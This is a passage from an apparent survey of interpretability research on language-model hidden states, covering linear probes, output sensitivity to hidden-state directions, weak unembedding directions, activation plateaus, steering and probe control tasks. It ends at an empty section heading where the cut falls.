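A linear probe on h(s) can therefore predict how the model will answer a question before the model has seen it. By the theorem, the same is true of every model with the same predictions, as long as Γ lies inside N and the linear function uses only directions of h(s) that lie inside M. The language probe on h₁ fails the second requirement, so it can work in one model and not in its twin. The probe in the theorem predicts the model's own answer rather than a human label, so it would reproduce the model's mistakes.

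Trained language models seem to be more regular than their predictions require. Researchers often find that the step from "easy" to "easiest" is parallel to the step from "lucky" to "luckiest". The theory guarantees this only inside N, but the parallels also appear in plots of the full vectors. Large distortions outside M and N would hide the pattern in such plots, so Marconato and colleagues infer that the distortions are small in these models. The models may happen to meet the diversity condition, or something about their training or architecture may favour more regular solutions. The argument concerns only the last layer, so it doesn't show how much the model ignores in earlier layers.

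### Nearly equal predictions

The theorems apply only to the last hidden state. At an earlier layer, a model could apply any invertible function to the hidden state, even a nonlinear one, and undo it at the start of the next layer. The model's predictions would stay the same, but a linear probe might stop working. The theorems also require the two models to share a vocabulary. Marconato and colleagues expect a version to hold for the tokens that both vocabularies share, but they haven't proved one.

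The most demanding requirement is that the probabilities be exactly equal, which is practically never true of two models trained separately. Nearly equal probabilities aren't enough if closeness is measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proves that the KL divergence between two models can be arbitrarily close to zero while no linear map comes close to aligning their hidden states.

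In two dimensions, their construction places the hidden states in clusters around a circle, one for each class, with each cluster pointing towards the output weights for its class. A second model has the same clusters in a different order. Lengthening the output weights makes both models more certain of the same answers, so their predictions converge, but the hidden states don't move and the order of the clusters still differs. When Nielsen and colleagues raised the length of the weights from 3 to 18, the KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, but the average canonical correlation never rose above 0.001.

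The two models differ on answers to which both assign very low probability. The KL divergence gives these answers little weight, but the hidden state's geometry includes its position relative to their output weights. Nielsen and colleagues found something similar when they trained image classifiers with two-dimensional hidden states on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In one model, the truck cluster lay between those for automobiles and ships, and in another it lay between automobiles and horses. The models had almost the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18, but a correlation of only 0.55. Although their accuracy was similar, their predictions were not nearly equal, since the KL divergence between the two models was about 1.1. In separate experiments on artificial data, wider networks learned more similar hidden states.

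A follow-up measures closeness by the logits instead. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, first subtract the average logit from every logit, then take the mean squared difference between the two models. They prove that if this difference is small enough, a linear map does nearly line up the last hidden states. A small KL divergence implies a small difference in logits only if no class has a very low probability. If τ is the lowest probability that either model ever gives to any class, then

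(logit distance)² ≤ (4(log τ)²/τ) × KL divergence.

For a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, τ is at most 1/50,000, so the factor in front of the KL divergence is at least 23 million, which makes the guarantee practically useless.

This matters for *distillation*, in which a "student" model learns to reproduce the predictions of a "teacher". In an experiment with images, a student trained with the usual objective, the KL divergence, lost attributes that a linear probe could recover from the teacher, while a student trained to match the logits kept them much better. Even if a student predicts well, a probe may therefore be unable to recover an attribute from it that could be recovered from the teacher.

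### Classifiers that leave useful information unused

The twin models are mathematical constructions, but a trained classifier might be expected to use whatever information helps it. To test this, Morwani, Batra and colleagues, in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, trained networks with a single hidden layer and checked whether each depended on only a few directions of its input. The question also applies to the later layers of a larger model, since developers often train a small network like these on a pretrained model's hidden states.

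Their test has two parts. Let P be the projection onto a small number of directions, and P⊥ the projection onto everything perpendicular to them. The first part mixes two inputs, taking the used component of one and the unused component of the other:

x_mixed = P x₁ + P⊥ x₂.

If the network uses only the directions in P, it should nearly always give x_mixed the same label as x₁. The second part is to train a new network on P⊥x alone. If the new network is about as accurate as the original, the unused component contains enough information to classify the input. Li and Short mixed digits in much the same way, but along an exact null space. The mixing test also works when the network only approximately ignores a component.

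On five image datasets, the label depended mostly on the used component:

| Dataset | Directions in the used component | Predictions that changed with the unused component | Predictions that changed with the used component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette, two classes | 1 | 6% | 47% |
| Digits joined to CIFAR photographs | 1 | 5% | 45% |
| Waterbirds | 3 | 7% | 36% |
| Imagenette, ten classes | 10 | 12% | 90% |
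| ImageNet | 150 | 13% | 99.8% |

In the ten-class version, a random second image has a different label about 90% of the time. Changing the used component changed the prediction about as often, so this component almost entirely determined the answer. Changing the unused component also changed the logits and 5% to 13% of predictions, so the networks almost ignored it, but not completely.

Morwani and colleagues also prove an exact version for an idealised case. Each input has several coordinates that are independent of one another once the label is known. A single threshold on the first coordinate separates the classes. The others also contain enough information to classify every input, but not with a single threshold. For example, a coordinate might be +1 or −1 for one class and 0 for the other. The theorem assumes an infinitely wide network, a standard way of setting its initial weights,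 and a training process that converges. The trained network then computes, up to a constant factor,

ReLU(γx₁ + 1) − ReLU(1 − γx₁),

where γ is the margin by which the first coordinate separates the classes. It ignores every other coordinate, however many there are, so mixing in another input's values for them never changes the output.

In the theorem, the unused coordinates predict the label only nonlinearly, so a linear probe on any one of them would fail. The theorem therefore does not show a network ignoring information that a linear probe could find. It does suggest that training is unlikely to produce the network that computed the label from b and c. When an easy linear feature and a harder nonlinear one both predict the label, trained networks tend to use the linear one.

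The unused information can still be useful. Morwani and colleagues removed from the inputs the directions that one network used, trained a second network on what remained, and combined the two. The combination was considerably more robust to random noise in the input than networks trained in the usual way.

### When only the reader changes

Whether a direction is ignored depends on the later layers. If a developer retrained only the output layer of the film-review network to identify the language instead, the previously ignored language coordinate would determine every prediction, even though the hidden states would be the same. In Marconato and colleagues' terms, retraining the output layer changes G and so can change M, but it doesn't affect F.

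Retraining only the last layer is an established way to stop a classifier from relying on misleading cues. In the Waterbirds dataset, most water birds appear in front of water and most land birds in front of land, so a network can do well by relying mainly on the background. Such a network often misclassifies water birds in front of land. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) proposes keeping every other layer fixed and retraining the last one on a small dataset in which all combinations of bird and background are equally common. The method assumes that the network already learns the features of the birds well enough in ordinary training, and that the only problem is that the last layer gives them too little weight.

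Suppose the last hidden state is (b, g), where b is +1 for a water bird and −1 for a land bird, and g is +1 for a water background and −1 for a land background. If the score for "water bird" is 0.5b + 2g, a water bird on land scores 0.5 − 2 = −1.5, and the network classifies it as a land bird. The background doesn't predict the type of bird in the balanced dataset, so retraining might change the score to 2b. The same hidden state, (1, −1), would then score 2 and be classified correctly. Before retraining, changing b alone could not change the predicted label, so a researcher who looked only at predicted labels might have concluded that the network ignored b.

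Since the hidden states stay fixed, a new output layer can only reweight the features they already contain, so any improvement from this method must come from information that was already there in linear form. How far the improvement goes is less clear. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) applies the method to medical data and finds that it can raise accuracy on the groups where the network does worst, but that the retrained network is still susceptible to misleading correlations.

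In language models, hidden states and the output layer develop together during training, and not always at the same pace. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, separated the two in Pythia, a family of open models with public checkpoints from throughout training. Between two checkpoints, the logit of a token with hidden state h and output weights w changes by

Δz = Δh·w + h·Δw + Δh·Δw.

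The middle term comes from the output layer alone. The logits by themselves don't show which of the terms is responsible for a change.

One of their tests used 320 prompts such as "The keys to the cabinet", for which the model should prefer "are" to "is". After 512 of 143,000 training steps, a linear probe on Pythia-6.9B's last hidden state, h, could tell whether the subject was singular or plural with almost perfect accuracy, but the model chose between the two verbs no better than chance. The probe could use whichever direction in h worked best, whereas the model's choice depended only on the component of h along w_are − w_is, which did not yet correspond to the subject's number.

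Despite this gap, the subject's number may already have affected the model's predictions for other tokens, since He and colleagues compared only the two verb forms. Closing the gap probably required changes to the hidden states as well as the output layer. When they combined the step-512 hidden states with output layers from other checkpoints between the start and end of training, even the best output layer did no better than chance.

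Swapping output layers in the smaller Pythia-1B gave more direct evidence. With hidden states from step 1,000, the output layer from that step chose the right verb 80% of the time, compared with 92.5% for the output layer from the end of training. The hidden states were identical, so the gain came entirely from the new weights. But accuracy fell to 56.6% after He and colleagues rotated the final output layer to match the earlier one as closely as possible. The gain therefore depended on how the final weights were oriented relative to the hidden states, and it doesn't show that the relations among those weights had become better suited to choosing verbs.

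Their results for ordinary text hold up better. On Wikipedia articles in nine languages, using the output layer from step 1,000 reduced prediction loss by 1.50 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms) for hidden states from step 256 and by 0.15 nats for those from step 512. In every language, early hidden states gave better predictions with an output layer from later in training than with their own, even after rotation.

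He and colleagues also trained small models of 31 million parameters that differed only in how fast the output layer learned. At a quarter of the normal rate, hidden states from step 256 worked best with the output layer from step 512, which reduced their loss by 0.91 nats. At four times the normal rate, every checkpoint's hidden states worked best with its own output layer. The final losses of all the models were within 0.06 nats of each other, so the delay had little effect on how well they eventually predicted text. They ran each setting only once. The output layer held about 42% of the parameters, compared with about 10% in Pythia-1B, so its learning rate may have a different effect in larger models.

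## How much of a language model's hidden state affects its output?

The output layers of language models such as LLaMA completely ignore at most one direction, so the question is how much each direction affects the output. To measure this, a researcher can move a hidden state a fixed distance along a direction and see how much the predicted probabilities change. The result varies with the input text, and the effect of a small movement can poorly predict the effect of a larger one.

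### Sensitivity to small movements

Shafran and Geva describe the output's response to small movements of a hidden state with a single matrix,

G = JᵀFJ.

The Jacobian J turns a small movement v of the hidden state into a change Jv in the logits. The matrix F is the derivative of the softmax, which turns a small change in the logits into a change in the probabilities p. It has pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) on the diagonal and −pᵢpⱼ everywhere else. For a small movement v of any length, the change in the predicted distribution is

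KL ≈ ½ vᵀGv.

The factor of one half comes from a Taylor expansion. The KL divergence between the old and new predictions is zero when the logits don't change and is never negative, so it has a minimum there and its first-order term vanishes. The next term is half the curvature times the square of the change. In terms of the logits, the curvature is F, so a change z in the logits gives ½ zᵀFz, and substituting z = Jv gives the formula. The quantity zᵀFz is the probability-weighted variance of z over tokens, so this agrees with the formula Wang and colleagues derived.

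Suppose two tokens each have a probability of 50%, and a movement raises one logit by 0.1 and lowers the other by 0.1. The variance of the logit changes is 0.01, so the formula predicts a divergence of 0.005. The probabilities become about 55% and 45%, and the exact divergence is 0.00499.

Shafran and Geva tested the formula on Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B. They moved hidden states along 64 random directions by distances from 0.3 to 128, and the predicted divergence closely tracked the observed one. The prediction grows with the square of the distance, so it varies by a factor of about 180,000 over this range. The overall match could therefore be close even if the prediction had sizeable errors at particular distances.

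The eigenvectors of G are perpendicular directions, and each eigenvalue λ measures the output's sensitivity along its eigenvector. To summarise how many directions share the sensitivity, the paper uses the *participation ratio*,

(Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ².

If k eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the ratio is k. The median ratio was 23.3 in Qwen, 24.8 in Gemma, 30.1 in Mistral and 47.2 in Llama, which is 0.7% to 1.2% of the residual stream's dimensions. The ratio was lowest in early layers, at 8 to 13, and rose to between 37 and 97 in late layers.

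These numbers are low partly because few tokens are plausible in any one context. If "is" and "are" were the only possible next tokens after "The keys to the cabinet", only the difference between their logits would affect the prediction. G would then have at most one nonzero eigenvalue, however many dimensions the hidden state had. With k possible tokens, it would have at most k − 1, as for a classifier with k classes. Real models give every token some probability, so the other eigenvalues are usually small instead of zero.

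The participation ratio measures how concentrated the sensitivity is and doesn't count the directions that matter. If one eigenvalue is 10 and a thousand others are 0.01, the ratio is about 4, but the thousand weak directions together account for half of the total sensitivity. A random movement has a small component along every direction, so about half of its expected effect would come from the weak ones.

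### Why a direction can matter in one context and not in another

G describes one hidden state in one context. After "The keys to the cabinet", the output might be sensitive mainly to a direction that separates "is" from "are", and after "The Colosseum is in", mainly to one that separates "Rome" from "Italy". Each context has an effective dimension of about 1, but the two directions can be perpendicular, and the sensitive direction could be different in each of a thousand such contexts.

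Averaging G over contexts makes this precise. For any direction v,

vᵀ(average of G)v = average of vᵀGv.

None of the terms on the right can be negative, so their average is zero only if every term is zero. For v to have no first-order effect on the output in any of the contexts, it must therefore be in the null space of every context's G. The intersection of these null spaces can be far smaller than the null space for any one context.

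Shafran and Geva found that the best direction for promoting a concept differed greatly between contexts. For each of 50 concepts, such as expressions of trust and geographic locations, they computed the best direction separately in eight texts unrelated to the concept. In early layers, directions for the same concept in different texts were nearly perpendicular. In later layers of most models, their cosine similarity was still below 0.2.

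Dissimilar directions could still have the same effect, so the researchers also tested each text's best direction in the other texts. In early layers, a direction from another text was less than 10% as well aligned with the concept as the text's own best direction, and in later layers at most 40%. These results concern the best direction for one concept at a time, so the sensitive subspaces of different contexts could still overlap considerably.

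### Three limits on a concept's effect

A direction can affect the output strongly without promoting the concept that a researcher has in mind. To separate these effects, Shafran and Geva mark every token that expresses a concept with 1 and every other token with 0, which gives a vector r. For a small movement v, the change in the total probability of the marked tokens is approximately

Covₚ(r, Jv) = σₚ(Jv) × σₚ(r) × Corrₚ(r, Jv).

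The covariance, standard deviations σ and correlation all weight tokens by their current probabilities. The paper calls the three factors capacity, responsiveness and alignment.

*Capacity*, σₚ(Jv), equals the square root of vᵀGv and measures how strongly the output responds when the hidden state moves along v. Mean-difference directions had about 90% more capacity than random directions, and linear probe directions had about 38% more.

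*Responsiveness*, the factor σₚ(r), depends on how likely the concept already is. If the concept's tokens have a total probability q, responsiveness is √(q(1 − q)), which is 0.5 at q = 50%, about 0.1 at 1%, and 0.01 at 0.01%. Larger interventions are limited in a similar way. As long as the generated text remained fluent, about 94.5% of the probability that an intervention added went to the 2.5% of tokens that were already most likely. Random directions showed the same pattern, so this limit seems to come from the context, whichever direction the researcher chooses.

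*Alignment*, Corrₚ(r, Jv), measures whether the movement favours the concept's tokens over others. In the paper's example, adding a direction for "green" to the prompt "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is" can raise the probability of answering "green". The output is most sensitive to changes at the last token, but the direction's alignment is only 0.14 there and 0.88 at the word "green" seven tokens earlier. The first-order effect is 3.2 times as large at the earlier word.

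A larger test on 16,000 passages of web text compared cases in the top and bottom quarters for each factor. Low capacity alone reduced the effect of steering by 84%, and low responsiveness alone reduced it by 95%. Low alignment could reverse the effect, so that adding a concept's direction made the concept less likely.

The product of the factors also helped choose where to intervene. At each step of generation, steering only the quarter of token positions with the largest predicted effect worked better than steering random positions in 19 of 20 combinations of model and layer, by 44% on average. The same vector can therefore work well at one token and poorly at another, so a test at a single position is weak evidence of the direction's effect in general.

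### Probes confined to sensitive directions

An ordinary probe can put weight on any direction that helps it detect a concept, including directions that hardly affect the output. Shafran and Geva trained *causal probes*, which are restricted to the directions that affect the output most. To find these directions, they averaged G over the training texts, counting effects on the next token and up to seven later ones, and kept the 128 eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. After each training step, they projected the probe's weights back onto these directions.

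The 128 directions make up only 3% to 4% of the residual stream, but the causal probes detected concepts with a median accuracy of 90.4%, compared with 93.8% for ordinary probes, which use the whole stream. The sensitive directions therefore contained most of the information needed to detect these concepts with a linear probe.

The restriction made a much larger difference to steering. The researchers added each probe's direction to the hidden state at every step while the model continued 16 neutral prompts. Another language model graded the continuations for fluency and for how clearly they expressed the concept. Causal probes scored 118% higher than ordinary probes in Gemma, 57% higher in Qwen, 23% in Mistral and 17% in Llama. Gemma and Qwen, which gained the most, also had the fewest effective directions, though four models are too few to establish a pattern. Causal probes often did only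 about as well as mean differences, which are simpler to compute, so the restriction mainly corrects a weakness of ordinary probes.

The experiment also suggests that sensitive subspaces overlap across contexts, because otherwise the 128 directions that matter most on average would be of little use in a new text.

### Confidence, attention and the weak end of the unembedding

At the final hidden state, a researcher can look for insensitive directions in the weights. The unembedding amplifies the directions with its smallest singular values least, but two papers from 2024 found that models use these directions indirectly.

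*Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (Cancedda, 2024) studied LLaMA-2 models and introduced the term "dark" for the weakest 5% of the unembedding's directions. Removing the dark component from the residual stream in early and middle layers raised the loss considerably, often more than removing the same number of random directions. This is evidence against the possibility that the models used the dark directions only to discard useless output.

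The main reason was that an attention head has to distribute a fixed total of attention over the tokens so far, even when none of them contains useful information. Heads often put the surplus on the marker that opens every text, which researchers call an *attention sink*. In the 13-billion-parameter model, an early MLP block adds a very long and almost entirely dark vector to this marker's hidden state, and that vector attracts the surplus attention.

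To confirm this, Cancedda swapped dark components between texts. This changed the hidden state of every token except the opening marker, whose hidden state is the same in every text. The sharp rise in loss disappeared, but it returned when Cancedda removed the dark component from the marker alone. Because this component never varies, a probe can learn nothing about the text from it. Replacing it with its average would change nothing, but setting it to zero sharply raises the loss.

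*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) examined entropy neurons, which adjust a model's confidence through the final normalisation. These neurons are in the final MLP block and have large output weights. In GPT-2 Small, they write almost entirely into the last dozen or so singular directions, where the singular values drop sharply towards zero.

Stolfo and colleagues separated a neuron's direct effect from its effect through normalisation by setting the neuron to its average value twice, once letting the normalisation scale adjust and once holding it fixed. Fixing the scale made little difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but it made the effect on the loss much smaller for six entropy neurons. A method that judges a neuron's importance by its direct contribution to the logits would therefore miss most of what some entropy neurons do. These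 neurons lower the model's confidence, which increases the loss when the model is right and reduces it when the model is wrong.

### Small changes in the logits that decide the prediction

Even with the normalisation scale fixed, the weakest directions of the unembedding matter more than their singular values suggest. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (Xu, 2026) argues that the total change in the logits is a poor measure of importance. Suppose a model gives "cup" and "glass" a probability of 50% each after "She poured the milk into the". Raising the logit of "cup" by 1 and lowering that of "glass" by 1 moves the logits by a squared distance of 1² + 1² = 2 and raises the probability of "cup" to 88%. Making the same changes to two tokens that each have a probability of one in a million moves the logits equally far but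 hardly affects the prediction. Raising the logits of both "cup" and "glass" by 1 also moves the logits this far, but leaves each word at 50%.

Two formulas show where the measures part ways. Let δᵢ be the change in the logit of token i, after subtracting the average change, and let V be the number of tokens in the vocabulary. Then

squared logit distance = (1/V) Σ (δᵢ − δⱼ)²,

2 × KL ≈ Σ pᵢpⱼ (δᵢ − δⱼ)²,

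with both sums over all pairs of tokens. The first counts every pair equally, and nearly all pairs consist of implausible tokens. The second depends almost entirely on pairs in which both tokens are plausible.

The singular values reflect only the first measure. Moving the final hidden state a distance α along a singular direction with singular value σ moves the logits a distance ασ. A direction has a small singular value when output weights differ little along it across the vocabulary as a whole, but the weights of the few tokens plausible in a given context may still differ along it.

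Xu tested this in ten Pythia, Llama and Qwen models with 70 million to 8 billion parameters. Xu sorted the singular directions into twenty equal groups, replaced each text's component in the weakest group with its average over other texts, and compared the effect with that of changes of the same length in random subspaces. The squared logit distance was only about 9% to 29% of the distance for random changes, but the KL divergence and the loss rose several times as much as they did for random changes. The most likely token changed in 25% to 48% of texts, compared with 10% to 29% for random changes.

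The effect varied widely between texts. For a typical text, the weakest directions raised the loss about as much as random ones did, and a tenth of the texts accounted for most of the average difference between the two. In most of these texts, the output weights of the two leading candidates for the next token differed a lot along the weakest directions.

These directions' share of the difference between the leading candidates was, on average, several times the 5% expected by chance. For two tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary, the share was below 5%. Much of this gap comes from word frequency. Pairs of common tokens had 7 to 11 times the share of random pairs, and the leading candidates had 1.3 to 1.6 times the share of common pairs.

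Xu also replaced the component in one text with the component from another, whose most likely token was the first text's second most likely. In nine of the ten models, this closed between 15% and 54% of the gap between the two texts in how strongly the model favored one token over the other, beyond the effect of random replacements. The result for the tenth model was inconclusive.

Earlier studies suggested that these directions matter little, since removing them hardly affected the ranking of the top tokens or accuracy on tasks. When Xu repeated one of the removals in Llama-3.1-8B, the original top token stayed first in 47% of texts, compared with 68% after random removals of equal length. The removals may have looked harmless in the earlier studies because those studies used different prompts or scoring, or didn't compare the removals with random changes of the same size.

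The weakest groups in the two Qwen models contain two or three directions with almost no amplification. Leaving them out raised the effect from about four times that of random changes of the same length to about eight times. The other directions in these groups are weak but far from null. Across the ten models, the mean squared singular value in the weakest group was 31% to 41% of the overall average, so calling the entire group a null space is misleading.

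In nine of the ten models, removing the strongest group of directions raised the loss at least as much as removing the weakest group. Xu claims that the weakest group has a large effect relative to how little it moves the logits.

This matters for compression, which often discards the directions with the smallest singular values. Xu removed 5%, 10% or 20% of the unembedding's directions in this order, replacing each component with its average. In every model, this raised the loss more than removing random directions did, even though it usually changed the logits less. At 20%, the extra loss was between 0.11 and 1.24 nats. Ranking the same directions by their expected effect on the prediction instead gave a loss 0.07 to 0.28 nats lower than random removal. Also accounting for how much real hidden states vary along each direction usually lowered the loss further. Xu did not retrain the models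 after the removal and tested only the final hidden state.

### Late layers that later layers hardly use

A direction can also affect the prediction even if no later block responds to it. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) skipped one layer of Llama 3.1 70B at a time and measured how much this changed what each later layer added to the residual stream. They mostly used ten maths word problems.

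Skipping a layer in the first half of the network substantially changed the later layers' contributions, while skipping one in the second half changed them much less. The late layers were still about as important for the current prediction as the early ones, because the output layer also reads what they write to the residual stream.

They then skipped layers only at earlier tokens and measured the effect at later ones. Apart from a few layers at the very top, the second half of the network had almost no effect on what the model computed at later tokens. It also affected later predictions much less than the first half did. The late layers seem mainly to refine the prediction for the current token.

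Csordás and colleagues found further support by applying the output layer directly to intermediate hidden states. The resulting predictions moved steadily towards the final one from around the middle of the network. Measuring only the responses of later blocks would have suggested that the model ignores most of what its late layers write, and measuring only later tokens would also have missed much of it.

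### Activation plateaus

The matrix G describes very small changes to a hidden state, but steering and patching often make large ones. *Activation plateaus and sensitive directions* (Heimersheim and Mendel, 2024) reports experiments in which small changes to a hidden state hardly affected a model's output, but the output changed quickly once they passed a certain size.

Rotating hidden states near the start of GPT-2 Small towards random directions, while keeping their length constant, barely changed the output until the rotation reached about 40°. When the rotation started from an artificial vector, drawn from a distribution with the same average and covariance as real hidden states, the output began to change immediately. Real hidden states therefore sit on *activation plateaus*, where the output is insensitive to small changes in most directions.

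The post also reported that the plateau was shorter in the direction of another real hidden state than in a random direction. Heimersheim became less confident of this after working with Lee on better baselines. Their paper, *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024), compared a new kind of random direction with directions from sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which are models trained to rebuild hidden states as sums of a few learned directions. Some SAE directions affected the output more than the random directions did and others less, depending on the type of SAE and its settings. Whether a direction looks unusually sensitive therefore depends heavily on the kind of random direction used for comparison.

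In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) took two prompts that differed only in the last word, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in". They replaced the hidden state after the first layer with mixtures of the two prompts' hidden states, from 0% to 100% of the second, and measured how far the model's final hidden state moved. As the second prompt's share increased, the final hidden state hardly changed at first, then jumped, and then was nearly constant again. With prompts that ended in similar words, such as "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the change was close to linear.

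They concluded that the residual stream contains *stable regions*, where the output varies little, separated by narrow boundaries where it changes quickly. Untrained models had no such regions, and the boundaries were sharper in larger models and after more training. The regions are also much larger than those in which a ReLU network is exactly linear. Moving the hidden state from one prompt's value to that of a dissimilar prompt typically crossed one boundary, while hundreds or thousands of units inside the MLP blocks changed sign. The output still varies slightly within a stable region, so the directions there don't form a null space, but small interventions could easily make it look as though they do.

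Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus*, later traced the plateaus to the MLP blocks. They repeated the experiment in GPT-2 Large and found that each layer made the plateaus slightly flatter and the boundaries slightly sharper. The plateaus disappeared when they held the output of the MLP blocks constant along the path between two prompts, but doing the same for the attention blocks made little difference. The Jacobians of the MLP blocks were small on the plateaus and rose sharply at the boundary, so a Jacobian measured at the starting point does not predict the jump.

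This seems hard to reconcile with how well G predicted the effects of much larger movements in Shafran and Geva's test. The depth at which the movement starts may be part of the explanation. Plateaus are most pronounced when many layers separate the intervention from the output, while Shafran and Geva's main plot covers movements 60% of the way through the network, though they report similar trends at other depths. Their comparison also covers such a wide range of effects that it may hide errors that are obvious when following a single path.

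*Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) tested one theory of why plateaus exist. Language models may represent more concepts than they have dimensions by using directions that are not quite perpendicular. Each active concept then interferes slightly along the directions of others. To compute reliably, the model would need to suppress this interference without suppressing real signals. It should therefore respond to smaller movements along one concept's direction than along a mix of two.

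They rotated early hidden states towards mean differences for concepts such as gender, wealth and various languages, and towards mixtures of two such directions. For each one, they recorded how far the hidden state had to move before the response in a late layer crossed a threshold. Let x and y be the components along the two directions, each divided by the distance needed when moving along that direction alone. The threshold points fit a curve of the form

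xᵖ + yᵖ = 1.

With p = 2, the curve is a circle, and a mixture of two directions has to go as far as either direction alone. With a larger p, mixtures have to go further. In Gemma-2-9B, the median p was 2.30 for pairs of concept directions and about 2.0 for random pairs. Concept directions also gave values above 2 in five other models. The difference is consistent but small, since at p = 2.3 an even mixture has to go about 5% further than either direction alone. In a toy network whose true concept directions were known, p was between 3 and 3.4, and it fell towards 2 as the researchers rotated the directions away from the true ones. The value for language models may therefore be too low if mean differences only approximate the directions the models use.

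G cannot represent this pattern because vᵀGv is quadratic (p = 2) and G has no more eigenvectors than the hidden state has dimensions. If there are more concept directions than dimensions, G cannot assign all of them higher sensitivity than the mixtures between them. The higher sensitivity along concept directions appears only when the hidden state moves far enough to leave the plateau.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim acknowledge a possible explanation other than error correction, which is that hidden states from real text lie near a curved surface and later layers push small departures back toward it. A high p is also not enough to identify a concept. In preliminary experiments, some of the directions found by searching for the highest p didn't otherwise behave like concepts.

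## Does a successful probe show that the model uses the information?

An ordinary probe can succeed by reading a direction that hardly affects the output. In the film-review network, the output weights show that the prediction doesn't depend on the language of the review. A large model's weights are much harder to interpret, so researchers have devised tests. Some check whether the probe learned the task itself instead of reading the answer from the hidden state, and others remove a property from the hidden state and measure how the output changes.

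### Why so much is decodable

A hidden state may retain nearly all of the text that produced it. Nikolaou and colleagues argued in 2025 that language models are *injective*, meaning that different prompts produce different hidden states. If so, every property that the prompt determines, from its language to its number of vowels, is a function of the hidden state. A powerful enough probe could identify the prompt and then compute the property itself. Hewitt and Liang had already pointed out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) that if hidden states lose no information, a sufficiently expressive probe with enough training data can learn any task.

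A probe's success therefore depends partly on the probe. Restricting the probe to linear functions reduces memorisation but doesn't prevent it. If the hidden state has d numbers, a linear probe can fit any yes/no labels on d + 1 examples, unless their hidden states all lie in one hyperplane. For LLaMA 7B, d is 4,096, so a linear probe can fit random labels on 4,097 examples.

Testing the probe on new examples exposes this kind of fitting only if the examples don't repeat words from the training data. Words often recur in language data, so a probe that has learned to recognise "cat" and label it a noun will also get the next "cat" right, even if the hidden state contains nothing about grammar beyond the word's identity.

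### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang measured how much a probe can achieve by memorising words. They worked with ELMo, an early language model, and a set of 45 part-of-speech tags. For their *control task*, they gave every word in the vocabulary a fixed random tag, so "cat" might always have tag 17. Grammar doesn't help predict these tags, so the probe can predict them only by memorising the tag for each word. They defined a probe's *selectivity* as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

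| Probe | Part of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe scored 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on the real task and 21.6 points higher on the random one, so the extra capacity helped almost entirely with memorising.

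Selectivity also changed a comparison between layers. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). The first layer's slightly higher accuracy may come from word identity, which probes can read more easily there.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agreed that probes need controls but objected to this control task. The task gives a word such as "love" the same tag every time, so the best strategy is pure memorisation. This makes it a poor imitation of a linguistic task, because in English "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb. Low selectivity therefore shows that a probe *can* memorise, but not that it did so on the real task.

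Researchers still use control tasks, adapted to the shortcut they want to rule out. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will recover the right answer. Patching works more often with states from early in the reasoning, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One of the paper's controls shuffles the labels among states at the same position. The paper compares probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random successful state above a random unsuccessful one. Guessing gives 0.5. All 50 probes at the main layers beat this control, by an average of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

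A probe can pass such a control and still decode information that the model does not use. In the film-review network, a linear probe decodes the language perfectly from one coordinate and would fail on random labels, so its selectivity would be high. Control tasks help to show only that the hidden state contains the information in an accessible form.

### Properties that the task does not need

A property can also be present simply because nothing has removed it. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentences, so tense couldn't help with the task. They then froze the networks and probed their hidden states for tense, using both past-tense and present-tense sentences.

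For one type of network, the probe was right 82.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the training data contained both tenses, it was right 82.9% of the time. The results were similar when the probe predicted whether the subject or the object of a sentence was singular or plural.

Most of this information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which had already been trained on other text. When Ravichander and colleagues started the networks from random vectors instead, the probe's accuracy on tense dropped to about 63%. Again, the accuracy was almost the same whether or not tense had varied in the training data.

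They also built an artificial task in which a network had to determine whether two strings of a's and b's began with the same letter. In one version, they inserted a "c" at a random place in half of the strings. The "c" was irrelevant to the task, but a probe could detect it with accuracy well above chance. Networks with smaller hidden states retained less information about it, which suggests that a network with spare capacity keeps irrelevant information by default.

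So a probe's success doesn't show that the task required the property. Even if the task didn't require tense, the later layers may still respond to it. A network trained only on past-tense text had no reason to learn either to use tense or to ignore it, so its answers might well change when it first processes the present tense. To find out, a researcher has to change the hidden state and check whether the output changes.

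### Removing a property and measuring the damage

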